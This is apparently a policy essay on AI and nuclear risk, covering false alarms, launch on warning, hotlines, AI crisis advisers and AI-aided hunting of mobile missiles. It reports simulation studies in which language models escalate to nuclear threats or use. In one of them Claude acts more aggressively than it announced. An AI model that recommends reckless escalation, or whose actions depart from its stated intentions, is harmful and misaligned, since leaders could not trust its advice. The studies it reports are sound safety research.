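The historical evidence is mixed. On 6 June 1980, bomber crews started their engines again even though officers had seen the same system produce false data three days earlier. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* points out that officers gave great weight to a display of random numbers even though their sensor data contradicted it. A polished AI assessment could be harder to reject, especially if nobody at headquarters could explain how the software had produced it. Petrov, however, rejected the computer's report because, according to Chatham House, he knew from experience that Soviet warning systems were patchy. He might have been less willing to doubt a more reliable system.

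Governments could also use any time that AI saved to launch faster. Suppose AI cuts five minutes from the assessment of a submarine attack that takes 15 minutes to arrive. The president could use those minutes to decide, but the military could also use them to launch silo missiles before the attack lands, which it previously had too little time to do. A country that had relied on riding out an attack might then adopt launch on warning. Podvig has opposed repairing Russia's early-warning system, according to Arms Control Wonk's *It's broken, so don't fix it* (2005). Whatever his reasons, a state that distrusts its sensors has more reason to wait before launching.

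### Giving leaders more time

A country could de-alert its missiles by storing the warheads separately, for example, or by requiring crews to visit each silo and reverse a physical change before launch. Launching might then take hours or days, depending on the method, and by that time leaders would know whether any incoming missiles had landed.

A country could also end launch on warning without changing its missiles, by removing the option from its war plans and training its forces to retaliate only after an attack had landed. This would prevent an authorised launch in response to a false warning as long as leaders kept to the policy, but the missiles would remain ready to fire. De-alerting them would also make a hasty or unauthorised launch physically harder.

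No-first-use and sole-purpose policies are less direct. Under no first use, a country promises not to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy has used them first. Under a sole-purpose policy, it says its nuclear weapons are only for deterring or answering a nuclear attack. Neither necessarily rules out launch on warning, since leaders who believed a false alarm would think the other side had already fired. The policies mainly help the other country, which has less reason to believe an alarm of an incoming attack if it believes the promise. This lowers *p* in the formula.

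### Objections and replies

The main objection to ending launch on warning is that a Russian attack might then destroy all of America's land-based missiles. Wright replies that even if all 450 silo missiles had been lost in 2015, about 1,050 warheads would have remained on submarines. It is hard to see why 1,500 warheads would deter Russia but 1,050 would not. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Biden administration also confirmed in 2022 that American forces could survive an initial attack and that presidents need not rely on launching under attack.

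The reply is less convincing if an attack could also destroy the president's ability to order retaliation, or if the enemy could find the submarines. A country can wait safely only if its command posts and communications would survive an attack. Automatic retaliation is a risky solution because it could fire by mistake. States with few hidden weapons have a stronger reason to keep launch on warning than the United States does.

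Critics also fear a race to re-alert. If both countries had taken their missiles off alert, one might start readying them in a crisis and the other might hurry to do the same. Whoever finished first could be tempted to attack. Wright answers that countries should end launch on warning, which would remove their reason to put missiles back on alert. This works if both sides have enough weapons that can survive an attack and have actually given up launch on warning. If one side secretly kept the option, the race could still happen.

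Nobody can verify a promise about war plans. Satellites might show warheads stored apart from missiles, but they could not show how a president would respond to a warning. This is a serious weakness if a country wants its promise to reassure a rival, but most of the benefit for false alarms doesn't depend on verification. If the United States stopped launching on warning, an American false alarm could no longer lead to an American launch, whether or not Russia believed the policy had changed. The United States could therefore make this change alone, without a treaty.

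Governments have still been reluctant to take missiles off high alert. President Obama promised to do so as a candidate, but Wright notes that the 2010 review of nuclear policy kept them on alert. Officials often argue for giving a president as many options as possible. If high alert mainly gives a president a few minutes in which to make an irreversible mistake, that argument is a poor reason to keep it.

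### The two remedies on the same cases

| False alarm | Could better software have recognised the error? | How long until people could tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Test scenario, 1979 | Only by comparing the display with the sensors | 6–8 minutes |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | Yes, but a simple check would have been enough | A few minutes, though the alert lasted 33 |
| Sunlight on clouds, 1983 | Possibly, with earlier examples of the glare | About 15 minutes, when radars could have seen any missiles |
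| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Perhaps slightly sooner, by its path | A few minutes |

A policy of waiting for an attack to land would have prevented a mistaken launch in all four cases, whatever caused the alarm. AI would have helped only if its developers had prepared it for the kind of error that occurred. In three of the cases, people needed better checks or communication more than better pattern recognition.

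The times in the table also support a modest case for AI. All four errors could have become clear before a land-based missile arrived, so even a few extra minutes might have made a difference. If a government refuses to give up launch on warning, faster and more accurate assessment could be its best protection. But that government would also depend most heavily on the software when automation bias was most dangerous.

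AI could remain useful after a country ended launch on warning. False alarms would no longer lead directly to a launch, but they could still cause bomber crews to start their engines and command planes to take off, and a rival that saw this might raise its own alert. When reporters asked during the 1980 alarms whether such a chain reaction was possible, an American official could not rule it out, according to the National Security Archive. Better software could prevent some of these steps, and leaders could question its conclusions without having to decide before the reported missiles were due to land.

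## Advice in a crisis: hotlines, AI advisers and what simulations show

An accurate warning system can show leaders whether missiles are in the air, but in a crisis they also have to judge what their opponents intend and how those opponents would react to each possible move. Hotlines let leaders ask the other side directly, and supporters of AI think it could give leaders better advice at home.

### What hotlines do

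In October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, the two governments had no direct line. A long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington in full. Before President Kennedy answered it, a second letter arrived with tougher terms. Khrushchev finally announced over Moscow radio that he accepted a settlement, partly because the usual channels were so slow.

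The American and Soviet governments opened a direct link in 1963. The link, often imagined as a red telephone, carried typed messages, which gave each side time to translate carefully and think before replying. In June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American planes flying towards the ship were only going to help it. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

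Later agreements made some messages routine. In 1971 the two sides promised to tell each other at once about nuclear accidents that could lead to war, and about unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems. In 1987 they agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, where staff exchange standard messages day and night. A 1988 agreement required at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches.

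The centres can keep working when leaders aren't talking. On 20 November 2024 the Kremlin said the secure line between the American and Russian presidents was not in use. The next day Russia fired the Oreshnik, a new missile that can carry nuclear warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Russian officials said their centre had sent Washington an automatic notice 30 minutes before the launch, and the Pentagon confirmed receiving a warning. The notice made it less likely that someone would mistake the launch for the start of a nuclear attack.

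### When nobody answers or nobody believes the message

India and Pakistan have had a hotline between their directors general of military operations since the 1970s. On 7 May 2025, India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan in response to an attack that had killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. The Indian director general, Rajiv Ghai, later said he had tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart, who rebuffed him. The fighting grew for three more days. By 10 May, India had hit air bases deep inside Pakistan, including one near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. That afternoon the Pakistani director general called Ghai, and they agreed to stop firing within an hour and a half.

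The hotline let the two armies settle the details quickly once both governments wanted to stop, but it is less clear that the hotline helped them reach that point. American officials had been calling both governments, and Donald Trump was the first to announce the ceasefire. Pakistan credited American mediation, while India denied there had been any. The call between the generals may only have completed a deal already reached through other channels.

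A hotline also helps only if governments use it. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to explain this publicly. Pakistan complained that India had not used the hotline. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

Even a message that gets through may not convince anyone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a missile is heading for a country whose leaders see a 10% chance that it is a deliberate attack. The other side calls to say the launch was an accident. If a state that had made a mistake would always call, but an attacker would make the same call half the time to cause delay, the chance of an attack falls only to about 5%. Now suppose the caller also gives the missile's exact target and grounds its bombers where satellites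 can see them. These steps would weaken a real attack, so suppose an attacker would take them only once in 100 attacks. The chance then falls to about 0.1%.

AI could translate hotline messages faster or point out ambiguous phrases, but slow translation did not cause any of these recent failures. AI could also help keep lines open during a war. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' report of a roundtable with more than 60 participants, mentions CATALINK, a proposed crisis communications system for nuclear-armed states. The report places AI that makes communications more resilient at the opposite extreme from AI with the authority to launch. Experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues rated a secure network of this kind more highly than any other policy. Building one would mostly take ordinary engineering and diplomacy.

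### The case for an AI adviser

When a leader can't reach the other side, or doesn't believe it, advice at home matters more. An American president in a nuclear crisis would consult a reference binder called the "Black Book". In the Federation's report, Austin Long, a former official on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, asks at what point replacing it with a computer would change the president's decision. The simplest replacement is a tablet showing the same pages. Developers could then add links to databases, software that infers what information the president wants, and finally software that recommends options with their pros and cons. Long thinks each step could be reasonable but would probably add risk.

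Ford, who compares AI with today's rushed briefing, suggests that such software could quickly revise a strike plan if a president wanted to spare or add targets, and could estimate how many civilians each version would harm. These tasks are mostly calculation, and a government could test the software in peacetime against the work of human planners.

Predicting how an enemy leader will react is much harder. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, nevertheless wants the Pentagon to build models that do this. Peters imagines asking such a model how China would respond if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model might give a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear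 strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several.

Nobody could easily check such figures. To be 95% confident that a risk estimated at 2% was not really 10%, researchers would need to observe about 29 similar crises with no nuclear strike on Hawaii, and no such crisis has occurred. The precise percentages could also mislead commanders about how far they can safely go.

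Leo Keay avoids part of this problem in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Keay wants to use AI to explore many ways a war could unfold, without claiming to know which will happen. Keay gave a language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then ran it hundreds of times on conflicts such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. In these simulations, nuclear use tended to begin when one side was about to lose the conventional campaign, well before its survival as a state was at stake. It usually stayed limited and rarely produced a clear victory.

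Keay reached similar conclusions in exercises with human players and treats the agreement as support. But the model had received material from human wargames, so the two results are not fully independent. The method is still useful for finding possibilities that planners have missed. In peacetime, analysts can look into an unexpected route to war, and they lose only some time if it turns out to be mistaken.

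AI has also become much better at general forecasting. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI programs. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with a gap of 20 points in spring 2025. This is strong evidence that software can make useful judgements about world affairs.

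However, matching good human forecasters is less impressive when the humans have little evidence to go on. The wide disagreement in the Carnegie Endowment workshops suggests that this is the case for nuclear escalation. A program trained on the same history has the same shortage of examples. The contest also used questions whose answers became known within months, which lets developers correct their programs. An AI adviser might face its first real test in a nuclear crisis, when a mistake could kill millions.

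Ford also doubts that AI can manage escalation, because this depends on the fears, values and politics of particular leaders. Faster advice might not be an advantage. A panellist at the Federation's roundtable argued that the time governments take to respond can calm a crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis, slow messages increased the danger, but Kennedy also had days to discuss his options before choosing a naval blockade. A hotline speeds up messages between governments without requiring either of them to decide sooner, whereas an AI adviser could lead a government to spend less time deciding.

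### How often models choose nuclear weapons

Researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated crises, partly to learn whether the models' advice would be dangerous. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) put models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that included no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their choices. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies.

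The best-known recent experiment is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself.

In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced a move and then chose its actual one. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one.

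| Model | Games in which it reached "limited nuclear use" or higher | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached "limited nuclear use" or higher on Payne's ranking of options by severity. Peters repeats this figure as the share of games in which AI used nuclear weapons, which is probably too high because two of the higher options were only threats to attack cities. Payne mentions three cases in which a state made such a threat when nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. If these came from three separate games in which nobody used one later, the true figure would be 17 games out of 21, or 81%. The counts also include accidents. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began with a less extreme choice that the simulation program escalated, so only Gemini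 ever chose all-out war deliberately.

No model chose any of the eight options for accommodation or withdrawal, even when it was losing. The mildest option chosen was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices. Payne counts this as a return to the status quo, though a real opponent might well see it as backing down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

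At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At higher levels, it acted more aggressively than it had announced in 60% to 70% of cases, which helped it win games with no deadline. If a government followed such advice, its rivals would soon stop believing its hotline messages.

A much larger study found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 9,514 prompts based on 151 scenarios written by experts. They ran each prompt five times per model, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. They chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. Each model recommended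 actual nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

Part of the difference comes from what the studies counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a single nuclear move was enough for a game to count as nuclear. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. Payne's rates were far higher, so the rules of the game must matter too.

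### What the rules reward

In Payne's game, the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear attacks weakened both armies, but the people they killed did not count towards the score. Some instructions also pushed the models towards nuclear use. In one scenario, the models were told that survival required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent was ready, and in another that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. A model that escalated may therefore have been following a good strategy under these rules.

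However, the rules did not force anyone to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about keeping allies, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons in 40 turns. GPT-5.2 reached the level of limited nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Against other models, it won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. The deadline games also had different stories and higher stakes, so Payne could not fully isolate the deadline's effect. Still, the result is worrying, because a real leader is most likely to want quick advice when time is running out.

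The board game in Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) rewarded nuclear use even more directly. Nine models each advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round. The opponent had no nuclear weapons, and a nuclear strike guaranteed victory with no retaliation. Touchent told each model that its leaders expected it to win, and the instructions did not mention civilians or ethics.

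GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, so its results show how much the setting matters:

| Setting | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Payne, games without a deadline | 17% of games, including any threats against cities |
| Payne, games with a deadline | 100% of games, including any threats against cities |
| Jensen and colleagues, separate policy questions | Under 2% of answers |
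| Touchent, a strike that guarantees victory | 93% to 100% of answers |

Calling GPT-5.2 either safe or warlike on the basis of one row would be misleading. Touchent's game shows that the model will recommend a nuclear strike if the instructions make winning the only goal. A real AI adviser would have different instructions, but its developers would still have to decide how much weight to give victory, civilian lives and the risk of further escalation. Kennedy and his advisers argued openly about such choices during the Cuban crisis. Developers might build these choices into an AI adviser's settings long before a crisis, without the president knowing.

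Forced choices can also make models look more extreme than they are. In the 25 arms control scenarios that Jensen and colleagues used, models could only cooperate with an agreement or refuse. ERNIE cooperated in 59% of answers and GPT-5.2 in 56%, while GLM and Gemini refused about 70% of the time. An adviser that refused so often could discourage a government from accepting treaties that would make it safer. But when the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of these questions, the models picked it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. Real negotiators usually do the same, so the high refusal rates are weak evidence of how the models would advise them.

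Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the models' training material also plays a part. Books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length, but much less is available about accepting defeat or ending a limited nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep most of their doubts private. A model trained on public texts could therefore learn a more warlike view than leaders actually hold. This is plausible, but hard for anyone outside the companies that build these models to check.

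Panda and Reddie's main objection is that games between language models provide evidence about language models, not about people. This is a serious problem for anyone who, like Peters, wants to use simulations to predict a human enemy. It matters less for judging whether a model would be a safe adviser, because that depends on the model's own tendencies.

### Whether the advice stays the same

An adviser should not change its recommendation without good reason. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers matched on 43% of the escalation prompts, with a range from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. Many of the disagreements were minor, such as between threatening conventional force and using it. But on 24% of the prompts, the same model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

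If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one out of five answers to the same question, an official who asks once has a 20% chance of receiving that recommendation. An official who asks five times has a 67% chance of seeing it at least once, but also sees that the model usually recommends something else. Asking repeatedly and showing leaders the full range of answers would therefore be safer than giving them one. Developers could also reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, which the researchers had set fairly high. That would make the answers more consistent, but not necessarily better. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also recommended nuclear use the most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

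The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. Averaged across the eight models, they chose nuclear options in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Some of this may be reasonable, since Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional invasion. Their answers often reflected such policies. In a sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

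Touchent found a larger effect from something that should not matter at all, the language of the prompt. The figures below show how often four of the models recommended a nuclear strike in English and in Japanese, with 30 answers for each figure:

| Model | Losing: English / Japanese | Level: English / Japanese | Already winning: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
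| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

The language the model reasoned in seemed to matter more than the language of the question. When Touchent asked Claude Sonnet the "already winning" question in English, it recommended a strike 93% of the time if told to reason in English and 37% of the time if told to reason in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often brought up moral costs and the deaths of millions, which the prompt had not mentioned. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about Hiroshima and Nagasaki may have shaped these associations, though the experiment could not test that.

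Asking for advice in Japanese would not be a reliable safeguard, because GPT-5.2 and four other models recommended a nuclear strike in most cases whatever the language. Instructing Claude Sonnet to reason in English raised its rate of recommending a strike from 40% to 93%. The instruction sounds like a harmless request to think carefully, so an official who added it to an adviser's settings would have no reason to expect such an increase.

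### Whether people would decide better

None of these three experiments tested advice to a human leader. Computer Weekly pointed out that Payne's study did not examine how people respond to an AI's recommendations. A leader might reject a reckless suggestion, accept it because of automation bias, or ignore good advice.

Suppose, with invented figures, that leaders without an AI adviser would wrongly escalate in 10 out of 100 crises. The adviser argues against escalation in eight of those ten, and leaders listen half the time, which prevents four mistakes. In the other 90 crises, the adviser wrongly recommends escalation nine times, and leaders follow it a third of the time, which causes three new mistakes. The number of wrong escalations falls from ten to nine. But if leaders followed the bad advice half the time, it would rise to 10.5. The experiments give some idea of how often models recommend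 escalation, but they do not measure how often leaders would follow the advice.

Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues also did not give the same tasks to people, so their results cannot show that models are more dangerous than human advisers. Comparing the models with real leaders, none of whom has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, would not be fair either. Leaders have faced few severe nuclear crises, and people may be more willing to use nuclear weapons in wargames than in real life.

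A better test would put teams of experienced officials through the same simulated crisis, some with an AI adviser, some with a human expert and some with only a written briefing. In some games, the researchers would make the adviser give bad advice to see whether the teams noticed. To detect a fall from 20% to 10% in the share of teams using nuclear weapons, they would need about 200 teams in each group, at the usual statistical standards. This would be expensive but possible for a government. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a wargame on AI and deterrence whose players had at least ten years of national security experience. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an Arctic wargame in which people played NATO and AI played Russia. That exercise was meant to evaluate the AI as an opponent, so it could not show whether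 AI advice would have helped the NATO team.

Touchent's comparison gives little reason to assume that greater ability alone would fix the models' advice. Claude Opus 4.6, the largest of the three Claude models, never recommended a strike in English when it was level or winning, but recommended one 90% of the time when it was losing. The much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 10% of the time. The models in these experiments date from 2025 and early 2026, and more capable ones have since replaced them. The newer models may give better advice, but a government would have to test each one with the instructions and data it would actually use, and repeat the tests after every update.

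AI is easier to defend as a tool for preparing people before a crisis. Panda and Reddie suggest using language models to write realistic wargame scenarios, help human players think through an enemy's options and find patterns in the notes afterwards. Leaders could practise with human staff and learn where their assumptions are weak, while experts corrected the software's mistakes. Teams already run such exercises without AI, but software could make them cheaper and more frequent. In a real crisis, leaders could still use the hotline to ask what the other side was doing.

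## Finding hidden missiles and submarines: the threat to retaliation

Leaders can risk waiting for a reply on the hotline, or for radar to confirm an alarm, only if they trust that enough of their weapons would survive an attack. Silos give them little reason for that trust, because an enemy can find them in satellite photographs, and Lieber and Press (2017) argue that modern weapons are accurate enough to undercut the protection that hardening once gave. Nuclear-armed states therefore rely heavily on weapons that hide and move. Britain keeps its whole force on submarines, while Russia and China use both submarines and missiles mounted on large trucks.

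A mobile weapon survives if the enemy does not know where it is when the warheads land. AI could threaten such weapons by combining satellite images, underwater sound and intercepted radio signals to find a launcher or submarine that human analysts would miss or notice too late. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, gave an early version of this warning for RAND, an American research organisation. Tracking and targeting was one of their two main examples, and they thought AI could make deterrence less stable by 2040 even if the technology improved only modestly.

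### How many warheads a search would take

Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher that can drive at speed *v*, and the attacker's warheads land a time *T* later. By then the launcher could be anywhere within a distance *vT*. If each warhead destroys any launcher within a radius *r*, the number of warheads needed to cover the whole area is about

*N* = (*vT* / *r*)²

Leaving no gaps between the circles would take about a fifth more. If the launcher is on a single road and could have driven in either direction, *N* is only *vT* / *r*.

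As an illustration, suppose the speed is 30 kilometres an hour and the radius is 3 kilometres. Suppose also that a satellite passes once an hour, analysts take 50 minutes to find the launcher in the images, ordering and launching the attack takes 10 minutes, and the missiles fly for 30 minutes. Different launchers come into view at different times, so in an attack on all of them at once, the latest pictures of some launchers would be an hour older than those of others. For the launchers with the older pictures, *T* is 150 minutes. The table assumes that AI cuts the analysis time to almost zero.

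| Satellites and analysis | *T* | Warheads per launcher, open country | Warheads per launcher, one road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly passes, human analysts | 150 minutes | 625 | 25 |
| Hourly passes, AI | 100 minutes | 278 | 17 |
| Constant coverage, human analysts | 90 minutes | 225 | 15 |
| Constant coverage, AI | 40 minutes | 44 | 7 |
| Constant coverage, AI and warheads steered in flight | Almost zero | 1 | 1 |

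Glaser and Fetter (2016) calculated that a few to a dozen American warheads would probably destroy a Chinese launcher seen driving down a highway. China then had about 25 launchers of the type they studied, so destroying them all would have taken 100 to 300 warheads, or as few as 25 if every launcher stood still for more than half an hour.

AI directly changes only one part of *T*, the analysis. It cannot make missiles faster or blasts larger, and the time between passes depends on how many satellites a country has. But the analysis matters more when satellites pass more often. AI cuts the number of warheads needed by a little over half with hourly passes, and by four-fifths with constant coverage. AI could also shrink the area to be targeted by learning which roads and hiding places the crews prefer. If it could rule out 90% of the open country in the second row, the number of warheads needed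 would fall from 278 to 28.

The defender can use the same formula. Driving a launcher at 75 kilometres an hour would raise the 44 warheads in the fourth row back to 278. Roads matter even more. Attacking 100 launchers would take 4,400 warheads at 44 each, which is more than the entire American military stockpile, but only 700 at seven each, which is less than half of the strategic warheads the United States now deploys.

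The case in the last row would need new weapons. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) points out that the United States has not let its nuclear missiles receive information after launch because it fears an enemy could interfere with the signal or even divert the warhead. Its ballistic missile warheads also cannot manoeuvre once the missile releases them, about ten minutes into the flight.

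### What the satellites can see

Optical satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get about 30% of the time over land. Faster image-analysis software doesn't help when clouds block the view. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that a satellite could have seen all four at once less than 1% of the time.

Radar avoids this problem, but constant coverage is expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that watching an area 75% of the time, at a resolution of one metre, would take 88 radar satellites at about $1 billion each. Commercial radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million, but each covers about a hundredth as much ground as those in the study. On these figures, the cost of watching a large region has fallen by half at most. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at the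 Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MacDonald simulated a radar system that could track launchers and estimated that it would cost a few hundred billion dollars.

The software then has to tell launchers from other traffic. If it mistakes only one ordinary vehicle in 10,000 for a launcher, it could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one, according to Fetter and Sankaran. Defenders can make launchers even harder to identify. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile carried by a truck that looked from the outside like a common lorry, and there were hundreds of thousands of those lorries on Soviet roads. Crews can also hide in tunnels, hang netting over roads, jam the radar or move when they know no satellite is overhead. MacDonald concluded in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023) that simple measures like these are enough to protect mobile missiles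 today.

In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft flew about 1,000 missions over six weeks in search of Iraq's 30 or so Scud launchers. They had no confirmed kills, and Iraq fired 88 missiles. People who doubt that anyone can find mobile missiles often cite this failure, but it is weaker evidence about China than it looks. Glaser and Fetter note that the United States had not mapped Iraq's launch sites beforehand, that China's launchers are much larger than Iraq's, and that a nuclear warhead needs a less exact location than a conventional bomb. But China is also far larger than Iraq and has much better air defences.

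Small countries with few launchers have more to fear from better detection than China or Russia do. North Korea, for example, has less land to hide missiles in and, with about 60 warheads, can lose fewer and still retaliate. The Pentagon has already tried training AI to spot signs that North Korea is preparing to launch a missile.

### Searching the sea

Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Modern submarines are very quiet, and shipping is making the oceans noisier. AI could pick out faint patterns in the noise and compare them with magnetic readings or the small waves that a moving submarine makes on the surface. But AI needs some trace of the submarine, and sometimes there is none. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a submarine moving at 5 knots, 100 metres down, makes no surface waves that a satellite could detect.

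American submarines also have almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean to patrol within range of Russia. Today's magnetic sensors can detect a submarine from only a few hundred metres away. Even if a future sensor could detect one from 5 kilometres, scanning that area once a day would take 10,000 aerial drones or 100,000 underwater ones. Between scans, a submarine moving at 5 knots could travel 220 kilometres, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 150,000 square kilometres.

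Submarines are easier to find where they must pass through narrow waters. During parts of the Cold War, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Fetter and Sankaran think an array of magnetic sensors could detect submarines in a passage such as the Luzon Strait, south of Taiwan. A state could respond by keeping its submarines near home and protecting those waters with its own sensors, or by releasing hundreds of cheap magnetic decoys for each submarine.

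### Whether AI could make a disarming attack possible

The strongest recent argument that AI could make a disarming attack feasible is about cost. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks such an attack is not feasible today mainly because it is too expensive. If AI took over most engineering work, a country with a large lead in AI might build military hardware for a tenth of the present cost by the mid-2030s. It could then afford fleets of radar satellites, underwater drones and missile interceptors, while a rival without such AI paid full price for every new silo or submarine.

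Pimpale's own figures don't easily support a tenfold saving. At two space launch companies, research and development made up 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales another 21% or 22%. Even if AI made all of that free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production, which includes materials and physical labour. Pimpale replies that components are also expensive mainly because of engineering. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can sell for over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. This is a fair point about specialised parts, but it may not apply to fuel, metal or launch sites.

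Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a *Foreign Affairs* article on AI and mutual assured destruction. Under mutual assured destruction, each side could devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike. In a March 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, they agreed that AI would make weapons easier to find, but an attacker would have to find nearly all of them at once, with no chance to rehearse. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each attempt is independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is 37%. Winter-Levy estimated that a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

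The attempts would not be independent, either, because a single kind of netting or decoy that fooled the software could save dozens of launchers at once. Researchers have found that small changes to an image can make a program misidentify it, and that the same changes often work on programs built separately. A defender might therefore be able to design such disguises without seeing the attacker's software.

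AI can also help the defender directly. It could plan routes and decoy movements, or generate fake radio traffic. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds of false transmitters for each real one would be fairly cheap. Orders to retaliate could travel through thousands of small satellites instead of a few large ones, so destroying some would matter little. Most of this protection would come from the number of satellites, but AI might help find intruders in the network. Hackers could also use AI, and Winter-Levy considers an attack on command networks the hardest threat to judge.

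Some people think an attack could be useful without destroying every weapon. The US government has long wanted to be able to limit the damage a nuclear enemy could do, and losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If an attack destroyed 90% of China's 620 warheads, 62 would remain. Most academic experts think that would still deter any sane leader, but it might not deter one who already believed that nuclear war was coming.

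On present evidence, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better case for the next several years, especially about submarines. But their argument assumes that rivals have time to respond, and they say very rapid AI progress could open temporary "windows of vulnerability".

### How fear alone raises the risk

A state may build more launchers because it believes they are vulnerable, even if they are not. Suppose its leaders want 20 launchers to survive any attack. If they think an enemy could destroy half their launchers, they need 40. If they think the enemy could destroy 95%, they need 400, and a rival that sees 400 launchers may build more weapons too. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the American think tank FPRI, predicts arms races and more dangerous crises for this reason.

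Building takes years, so in a crisis a worried state would have to use other methods. According to Glaser and Fetter, China keeps its mobile missiles in garrisons in peacetime and stores the warheads separately. To prepare for war, it would have to mount the warheads on the missiles and drive them out. AI could help the United States notice these preparations within minutes. American commanders would then know that the missiles were about to become much harder to find, and that any attack would have to come soon. Chinese leaders would know this too. Dispersing the missiles early could look like preparation for an attack, but waiting could leave them trapped in their garrisons.

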